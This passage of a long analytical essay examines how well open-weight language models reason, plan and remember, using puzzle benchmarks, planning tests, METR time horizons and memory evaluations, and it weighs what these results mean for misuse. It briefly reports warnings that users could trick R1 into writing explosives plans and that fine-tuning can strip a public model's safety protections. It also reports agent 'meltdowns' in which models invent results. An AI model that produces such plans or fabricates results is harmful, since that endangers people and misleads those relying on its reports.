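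Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. The models could not have written out all 32,767 moves within their limits. This is a weak test of reasoning, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. Shojaee and colleagues excluded such tools for that reason. But someone who only wants the puzzle solved can run the program, and a criminal can likewise use any method that works.

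Later experiments tested the two objections separately. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still struggled at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four discs on and often moving the same discs back and forth. When given only solvable versions of River Crossing, however, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

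*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also retested Tower of Hanoi. The models had 30,000 tokens available and never reached that limit, so it was not the main reason they failed.

A small, constant error rate could produce much of the apparent collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing all 2^n − 1 moves is p raised to that power:

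| Discs | Moves | Chance of success if p = 0.99 | Chance of success if p = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If p were 0.99, a model would look competent at five discs and hopeless at ten, even though it was equally accurate on every move. If the errors came from carrying out the procedure, this would also explain why having the correct one didn't help. It doesn't explain why the models wrote shorter reasoning for harder puzzles.

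If unreliability is the problem, software around the model can help. In one method, called atomic decomposition in *LEAD* (2026), the model is given only the current position, produces a single move, then starts afresh with the new position. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that MAKER, a system built around language models, solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without any correction, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing. MAKER's success is little evidence of how well models reason unaided, but it weakens the second premise, that serious misuse requires the model itself to have the ability.

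Newer models also collapse at higher levels of difficulty than earlier ones. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several on puzzles of increasing difficulty. In one, the model had to find true or false values that satisfied a set of logical conditions. Most models started to fail at level 3, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had a perfect record up to level 6. On Checker Jumping, which was harder, some models collapsed at level 2 and nearly all had by level 5 or 6, although GPT-5 Pro lasted longer than the rest.

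Together, the tests support a limited version of the first premise. R1 and its successors reason, but unreliably, especially over hundreds of unchecked steps. Their unreliability matters less to someone who can test each piece of the work, for instance by running the code.

### Adding reasoning to models already released

DeepSeek's smaller models matter more for the third premise. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning several Llama and Qwen2.5 models, which Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba had published before R1 came out. The training examples, which R1 had helped to produce, each contained a problem, the working and an answer. In this method, called distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The smaller models needed no reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues report that they reasoned better than the original developers' instruction-tuned versions.

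Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues wanted to find out how little training would be enough. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), they fine-tuned an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on only 1,000 examples. (The "32B" means that it has 32 billion weights.) They also compiled the scores of other models:

| Model | Reasoning examples used in fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
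| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Not applicable | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 32B fine-tuned by DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview (closed) | Not known | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

MATH-500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. AIME 2024 has only 30, of which s1-32B solved 17 and the original Qwen model solved 8. That is a large improvement, but each problem is worth over three percentage points. Both fine-tuned Qwen models beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, at mathematics but remained well behind it on the science questions, perhaps because those depend more on knowledge that a short course of training doesn't add.

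To build their 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions and had a closed Google model write out the working and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then chose a varied set that favoured long working. Choosing 1,000 at random, or by length or variety alone, cut the AIME score by around 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain.

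The training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $21. The figure leaves out building the collection and running the experiments that came before, but others can skip most of that work because the team published its data, code and model.

They also found a way to make the finished model reason for longer. When it was about to stop, their software replaced the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait", so the model continued. In one example, s1-32B had counted two r's in "raspberry", then rechecked after the added word and found the third. The method raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%. The gains levelled off after about six repetitions, and too many could send the model into a loop. The method doesn't change the weights, so anyone running an open-weight model can use it, whereas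 users of a closed model depend on what the developer allows.

A defender of the third premise could reply that the ability was already present. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues from the 1,000-example result that reasoning was already latent in Qwen's weights. This is well supported. A thousand examples cannot teach much mathematics, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the set correct, so the model probably learned to work at length and check itself more than it learned new facts. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning likewise depended on starting with a model that already succeeded sometimes.

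For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, it matters little whether later training creates an ability or brings out one the model already had. A test of the original Qwen model would have shown it to be weak at competition mathematics, but a few chip-hours of training made it strong. The test would therefore have underestimated what the downloaded weights could be trained to do. To get a better estimate, the developer would have to fine-tune the model before publication and test the result.

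Distillation needs good examples. Both projects took theirs from a stronger model, and a developer in 2024 could not have known which models would be available for this a year later. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the later s1.1 models were trained on R1's reasoning instead of reasoning from Google's model. R1's release therefore also made it easier to improve models that other companies had already published.

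The added risk may still be small, since anyone who can download R1 doesn't need to teach an old Llama model to reason. But the smaller models run on much cheaper hardware. R1 has 671 billion weights, about 20 times as many as the 32-billion-weight Qwen model that came within eight points of it on AIME.

These results show that fine-tuning can add reasoning in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, science, but they do not measure misuse. Guo and colleagues warned that users could trick R1 into writing dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning made such plans more workable. They also acknowledged that fine-tuning could weaken a public model's safety protections, so one person could make the same model more capable and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

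### How far open models trail in 2026

R1 shortened the time open models took to catch up with closed ones. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML test of machine-learning tasks, an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after o1-preview.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Its earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The index covers more than reasoning, but it allows a comparison of R1 with its successors:

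| Model | Access | Release | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | Open weights | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open weights | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | April 2026 | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had passed GPT-5 by April 2026 but had not reached Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. Its successor, Kimi K3, followed in July. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own tests K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but fell behind Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are weaker evidence than independent tests would be, because Moonshot has an interest in the outcome.

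A separate index, from the company Artificial Analysis, showed a similar lag in June. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the open-weight GLM-5.2, with 51 points, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. When the leading models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a sizeable gap in points.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. It concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

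Epoch AI's newer results on particular skills also point to a longer lag for open models. In one test, models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on this test in September 2026, and gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber tasks.

The practical use of open models has changed more than their lag behind closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they describe GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

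Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), about four times as many as R1. That is far too many to run on most people's computers, but smaller models are improving too. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. People without access to a data centre therefore get a given level of ability only months later.

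## Tests of formal planning, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

LeCun listed planning separately from reasoning, and the training that improved R1's mathematics may not have taught it to plan. Since 2022, researchers have tested language models on formal planning tasks, which have exact rules, so a program can check every answer. The early results supported LeCun. By 2026 the best closed model solved about as many tasks as specialised planning software, while the open-weight R1 solved fewer than half of the tasks.

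### A task with three blocks

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, are on a table. C sits on A, and B stands alone. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The state is the list of facts that are true at a given moment. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, nothing is on top of B or C, and the hand is empty. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The hand can pick up a block from the table only if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and the block is no longer on the table. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. This plan achieves it:

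1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

Once C is out of the way, the hand has to put B on C before it puts A on B. Putting A on B first would achieve half of the goal, but the hand would then have to take A off again to move B. A planner therefore has to consider how achieving one part of the goal affects the rest. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical as the number of blocks grows, since three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements, five in 501, and ten in about 59 million.

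Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A program goes through the actions in order from the initial state, updating the state after each one and rejecting the plan if an action's preconditions don't hold. It then checks whether the final state meets the goal. Any plan that works passes, even an inefficient one. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-4 moved a block unnecessarily and took six actions when four would have been enough, but the plan was still valid.

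### PlanBench and the disguised names

PlanBench is a set of planning tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. It covers stacking blocks, delivering packages, and related skills such as changing a plan after something unexpected happens. The group has tested most new models on the same 600 block problems, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 actions.

The group suspected that models could produce correct plans without working them out, because the web contains many examples of block stacking. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compared this to a job-interview question. The first candidate may have to work out the answer, but once the question is in question banks, it mostly tests whether candidates have studied them. He called this "approximate retrieval", meaning that the models produced something close to text in their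 training data.

To make retrieval harder, the researchers renamed the objects and actions but kept the rules the same. Some of the new names are misleading words, and others are random strings. For example, *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) replaces "at dog kitchen" with "p2 o1 o3". Ordinary planning software ignores the meanings of names, so renaming doesn't affect it.

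The disguises defeated the early models almost completely. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and two other models of its time solved at most 1.3% of the disguised problems when asked for the cheapest plan. The next generation did better with ordinary names but hardly at all with disguised ones. These are the results when the models received no worked example:

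| Model | Access | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open weights | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | 97% | 42.6% |

People also find a problem harder when its words mean nothing, so a lower score with disguised names does not prove that a model was retrieving its answers. Retrieval becomes a more convincing explanation after a further test in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), which gave GPT-4 the translation back to ordinary names. A model able to combine the two steps could have translated the problem and then solved it as before, but GPT-4's score rose only to 10%.

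OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to make real progress on the disguised problems. Valmeekam and colleagues invented a new disguise from random strings in case the model's training data had included the original, and o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it scored 94% on package delivery with ordinary names and 52% with disguised ones. A few months later, R1 came close to o1-preview's score on the block problems, at about $2 per 100 problems compared with $42 for o1-preview.

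These models were still unreliable outside the original test. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and requiring at least 20 actions, it solved only 23.6%, even with ordinary names. They also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. A burglar who relied on such a model might follow a plan that could not work.

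Kambhampati has since moderated his position. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), he, Stechly and Valmeekam called the new models "a clear step up" on these problems. But they described the training, in which a checker picks out the successful attempts, as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". On this account, the model gets better at guessing right without necessarily learning a procedure that works for problems of any size. They left open whether reasoning models had gone beyond retrieval. In July 2026 Kambhampati spoke about checkers again at a planning workshop, in a talk titled *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models* (2026).

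Kambhampati recommends a loop in which a model guesses a plan and a separate program tests it, then returns any errors so the model can try again. Models from before o1 reached 82% this way on some of the PlanBench block problems.

### 360 new tasks

PlanBench's problems are small, and its original ones have been public for years. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems, and they have since added models from 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which researchers compare planning software, and generated 45 new tasks in each. The domains include stacking blocks, running a lift, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest block task has 477 blocks, and some tasks require plans of more than 1,000 steps.

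Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt gave the rules and the task in PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems, along with two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. A program called VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three planning programs, which search systematically for a sequence of actions, for up to 30 minutes per task. The three were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition.

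| Model or program | Access | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with disguised names (of 360) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | Planning program | 204 | 204 |
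| DecStar | Planning program | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small, and it depends on which domains the researchers chose. The model did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. It solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23, and all 45 tasks about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But it solved only 16 of the tasks in which planetary rovers collect samples and send back data, and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, it solved 15 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

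Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer tasks with disguised names than with normal ones, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and R1 solved 41% fewer. The newer models therefore depend less on familiar words, though they still benefit from them. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 block tasks with disguised names and 35 with normal ones.

A model might also recognise a disguised domain and use methods it remembers from training. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Sokoban and the blocks, and never recognised the other four. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success. By the paper's figures, the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 141 to 134 in the domains it didn't recognise and from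 104 to 97 in those it did. If its success had depended on recognition, the loss should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

R1 showed a different pattern, falling from 50 solved tasks to 12 in the four domains that Gemini recognised, but only from 107 to 81 in the others. On the blocks alone, it fell from 19 to 3. R1 may have relied on ordinary names to recall methods for well-known puzzles, although the four domains may just be harder to follow without meaningful words.

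These results contradict the strong version of the first premise, that language models cannot plan. One of the models that contradicts it, R1, is open-weight. It produced 93 valid plans for new tasks with meaningless names, while GPT-4.1, a later closed model without R1's kind of reasoning training, produced none. Corrêa and colleagues tested no newer open-weight model. Kimi K2.6 has passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, so today's best open models may plan about as well as GPT-5, but that is a guess because the index mostly measures other skills.

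### Planning with ordinary software

The planning programs used one processor core and 8 gibibytes of memory, as much as a cheap laptop has, and often finished within seconds. R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on specialised chips. On the disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, but they expect classical planners to keep a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest possible plan.

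Good planning software is free and has been public for years, so someone who can already write a problem in PDDL gains little from a language model's planning ability. However, few people can write PDDL, and language models are good at translating ordinary descriptions into formal ones.

*SokoBench* (2026) describes a system that uses this skill. People wrote the general rules of Sokoban in advance, and the language model only describes the particular puzzle. One program checks the description for mistakes, then a planner such as Fast Downward finds the solution. Chen and colleagues had models write a short Python program for each domain, which chose the actions for every task in it. These programs solved more problems than the planning software did within fixed limits on time and memory. Their models sometimes did better with meaningless symbols than with ordinary words. This is hard to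 explain by retrieval, but the researchers wanted more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, recommends hybrids of this sort. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he still counts planning among the models' persistent weaknesses. He describes a Tufts University experiment on a small Tower of Hanoi task, in which a system with a conventional planner succeeded 95% of the time and the best robot-control model without one succeeded 34% of the time. If he is right about hybrids, that is a reason to doubt the second premise, because a criminal can also connect a downloaded model to a free planner. But the hybrid works only if someone can state the rules of the situation exactly, which is easier for a grid of boxes than for a company's staff.

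### Do errors multiply?

LeCun expected long plans to fail. He argued that every token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer off course, and that these chances accumulate. If each step, such as a move in Tower of Hanoi, has an independent chance e of going wrong, all n steps are right with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-step plan has about a 37% chance of success.

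The longest valid plan in Corrêa and colleagues' results came from GPT-5 and had 1,729 steps. If e were 0.01, the chance of producing a valid plan of that length would be about 3 in 100 million by the formula, and the chance of succeeding at least once in 45 tries would be roughly one in a million. For an even chance in a single try, e would have to be about 1 in 2,500. So GPT-5's error rate on this task was almost certainly far below 1%.

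The plan was for a lift, and lift tasks have a simple but wasteful solution. The lift can carry one passenger at a time, going to their floor, letting them on, going to their destination and letting them off. The largest task has 470 passengers, so this method would take at most 1,880 steps. GPT-5's plan is therefore good evidence that a model can follow a routine for a very long time without a mistake. It is weaker evidence of foresight, since lift tasks need less of it than the three-block example, which takes only six steps.

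The formula also ignores self-correction. A model that writes out its reasoning can notice a mistake and fix it before giving the final plan, so only the errors it misses count:

| Share of errors caught | Remaining error rate per step | Chance of success, 100 steps | Chance of success, 1,729 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00000003 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

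This calculation still treats the remaining errors as independent, which LeCun himself called a strong assumption. Self-correction makes that assumption less plausible, because whether an error survives depends on what the model writes next. Errors can also make further errors more likely, and Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

Such clustering can raise the chance of a perfect run. Suppose a model makes no errors in half of its runs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is about 0.57, compared with 0.37 if every run had a 1% error rate.

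Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed customer-service tasks for a shop 61% of the time, and succeeded on all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%. The model evidently succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed consistently on others. Repeating an attempt therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, though a criminal may need only one success.

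Longer plans fail more often, as o1-preview's results on the larger block problems showed. But the formula doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of a language model's plans, because training can reduce e and checking can remove many of the remaining errors. Checking is less useful once a step has been carried out. A model that is still writing a Sokoban plan can delete a move that pushes a box into a corner, but a player who has made that move can't pull the box out, and an intruder who has set off an alarm can't undo that either.

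### Unclear goals, hidden facts and opponents

Formal planning tasks have a precise goal, a complete description of the starting state and actions that always have the stated effects. Real projects often lack all of these. A fraudster who wants to "make money from this company" has to decide what that means before planning anything. An intruder doesn't know at first which computers are on the network or which of them hold anything valuable, so the plan has to include finding out. A defender may notice the intruder and change the passwords halfway through. Scores on the 360 tasks don't show whether a model has the skills to deal with these problems. Simulated attacks on computer networks, such as those that evaluators ran with Kimi K3, test some of these skills more directly.

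METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks closer to ordinary work and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, or that anyone can rely on it for a job of that length.

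METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer say much about how far the best models have advanced.

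Most of METR's tasks are software work with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Unlike the formal puzzles, they require a model to explore, write code and recover from mistakes. But nobody is trying to stop the model, and it doesn't have to decide what counts as success. The horizons are therefore better evidence about routine programming than about a long fraud in which the victim gets suspicious.

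GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview are all closed, but Khanal and colleagues measured how the performance of ten open models changes as tasks get longer. They gave the models 396 tasks that would take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to two hours or more, and ran each task three times with each of two scaffolds. They divided every task into parts and gave credit for the parts completed. In one programming task, finding the cause of a slow database query earned 0.25 and fixing it earned another 0.35.

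On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest jobs to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing, such as merging inconsistent spreadsheets, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. If errors simply multiplied with length, both scores should have dropped sharply. The difference may be partly because a job that takes a person hours can take a model few steps. The scores also include partial credit, which obscures how often a model finished everything.

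The researchers also looked for "meltdowns", in which a model stops making sensible progress and starts to contradict itself or invent results. The strongest models melted down most often, in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to those models' more ambitious plans. Their detector flags a sudden increase in disorder in the model's choice of tools, so it could miss a model that just repeats the same command. A scaffold with a simple memory of earlier events did not improve any of the ten models' scores on the long tasks, and it lowered some.

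## GPT-5's zero for long-term memory, and the memory that software supplies

Language models lack persistent memory more clearly than any other ability that LeCun called missing. A model learns nothing from its conversations once its training is finished, and in October 2025 a group of researchers gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories. But ordinary software can save what happens in one session and give it to the model in the next, so the system as a whole can retain information that the model alone can't.

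### Ten abilities, one of them at zero

GPT-5's zero comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Bengio and Marcus. Companies and researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many senses. The paper defines it as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies almost all the major clinical intelligence tests, and makes each worth 10% of the total score.

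| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

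Storage means taking in new information and keeping it. Retrieval means recalling stored knowledge quickly and without making things up. GPT-5 earned full marks for planning, which is part of on-the-spot reasoning, but planning counts for only 1% of the total.

The storage tests come in three kinds. Linking new pieces of information counts for 4%. For example, the tester introduces several fictional people, each with a job and a hobby, and later asks which one is the botanist. Remembering the gist of something, such as a 3,000-word story, counts for 3%, and so does exact recall, such as repeating a phone number or a limerick. In most of the examples, 48 hours' worth of other experiences come between the lesson and the question. The tester must ask the question in a new session with external tools turned off. Both models scored zero on all three.

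### Why a model forgets between sessions

A language model calculates each token from its weights and the text in its context window. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, and a new session starts with an empty context window. If a user mentions on Monday that a client can't eat nuts, the model's calculation in a new session on Thursday is therefore the same as if the user had never mentioned it.

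Monday's conversation can affect Thursday's answer only if someone puts part of it back into C or changes W. Long context windows, summaries, notes and search work through C, while fine-tuning changes W. Hendrycks and colleagues block the use of C by asking the question in a new session with external tools turned off. They would accept a system that updated W as it learned, but ordinary use of GPT-4 and GPT-5 doesn't update W, so the two models could pass only by guessing.

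*A bad definition of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a zero is unsurprising when the testers have turned off the tools. It also questions why they let GPT-5 use a chain of thought, since writing out the working uses the model's skill with language to make up for weak logic, much as a notes file makes up for weak memory. One possible answer is that the model produces a chain of thought by itself within a single session, whereas a notes file needs other software. That difference may matter to someone comparing machine minds with human ones, but not to someone who can use both techniques to get a job done.

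Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", because they argue that a strength in one area can hide a serious weakness in another and create a "brittle illusion of general capability". Long context windows let programmers load a whole codebase at once, but this is slow and expensive, and it doesn't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Search over stored text retrieves facts, but they consider it no substitute for a memory that grows with experience. They compare the lack of such a memory to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the situation in every interaction.

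### Disputes over the total

Another criticism is that GPT-5's 57% is too generous. An ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with a family of averages in which a number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Two scores of 100% and 0% have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero.

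Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%. These scores depend partly on an arbitrary tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zeros, because a true zero would make the geometric mean zero. With this substitution, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, and a smaller number would have lowered it.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores. Their definition also leaves room for judgement about test conditions, such as whether to allow a notebook. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human" conceals choices about which humans, which tasks and what "conditions of access and effort".

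In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati's "GPT-6?" is a simulation in which he raised GPT-5's memory score to 30% and kept its other scores the same. But if a 2026 model's weights stay fixed during use, it should fail the storage tests for the same reason GPT-5 did.

These totals don't measure danger. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" as AI that can engineer new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI" as AI that can carry out multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure. They say either could arrive before or after AGI. So by their account, a model could be very dangerous while falling short on some of the ten abilities.

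### Five substitutes for memory

The simplest substitute is a long context window. The software keeps the whole history and sends it to the model again with each request. When the window is full, the software usually drops the oldest text. The model may then fail to follow an instruction from the beginning of the project or repeat an experiment that has already failed. Performance can also decline before the window is full, because a model may overlook one relevant line among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

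When the context window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, a method called compaction. The model has to choose what to keep before it knows the next task, so it may leave out something important. Repeated summaries increase this risk. If each one has an independent 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has about a 35% chance of surviving ten. A model working from a poor summary may understand the project in general but get a figure wrong. If the summary recorded a decision without the reason, the model may also return to an idea it had rejected.

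A file of notes lasts from one session to the next. Either the model or the user can write it, and the software puts it into the window at the start of each session. The model loses anything that nobody wrote down. Notes also go out of date, so a model may keep using a password that has since changed. When *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) took account of whether systems used outdated memories, the scores of all the language models and memory systems it tested fell sharply.

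With search, the software keeps the full record outside the context window, divides it into passages and pastes those that best match the current request into the window. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The stored record stays complete, but the model receives only what the search finds. A request to book a restaurant doesn't mention allergies, so the search may not return the sentence about nuts, and the model will then book a Thai restaurant without any sign that something is missing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even a system with perfect recall of stored facts can fail if it retrieves irrelevant text or overwhelms the context window.

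Fine-tuning a model on new material, such as a company's manuals, puts information into the weights, so the model can use it without any text in the context window. The model tends to learn general patterns better than exact wording, and the training can damage older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mistakes are also harder to trace than in a notes file, where a wrong line is easy to find and delete, because the weights don't store each fact as a separate line. When fine-tuning fails, the model usually gives confident answers that are slightly wrong or becomes worse at something unrelated.

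### How well open models keep notes

Researchers have built several tests of these systems. LongMemEval, an older one, checks whether a system can pick out facts, combine information from several sessions, keep track of dates, replace outdated facts and indicate when it has no relevant memory. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that memory systems' published scores range from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test.

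In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked at where such systems fail. Their test has 3,065 long histories of a user working with an assistant, each with about 17 sessions and 20 questions. They tested four closed models and 16 open-weight ones. After each session, the model wrote down what was worth remembering, then revised its stored memories, for instance by deleting any that were no longer true. When a question came, it selected up to 16 memories and answered from those. The researchers also gave every model the same questions with the correct memories, which people had checked.

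| Model | Access | Correct answers, right memories supplied | Correct answers, own memories | Share of checked memories written down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 95.0% | 74.9% | 18.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 94.3% | 71.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 96.3% | 70.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open weights | 92.5% | 66.2% | 20.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | 94.7% | 61.6% | 8.4% |
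| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 85.2% | 42.4% | 24.3% |
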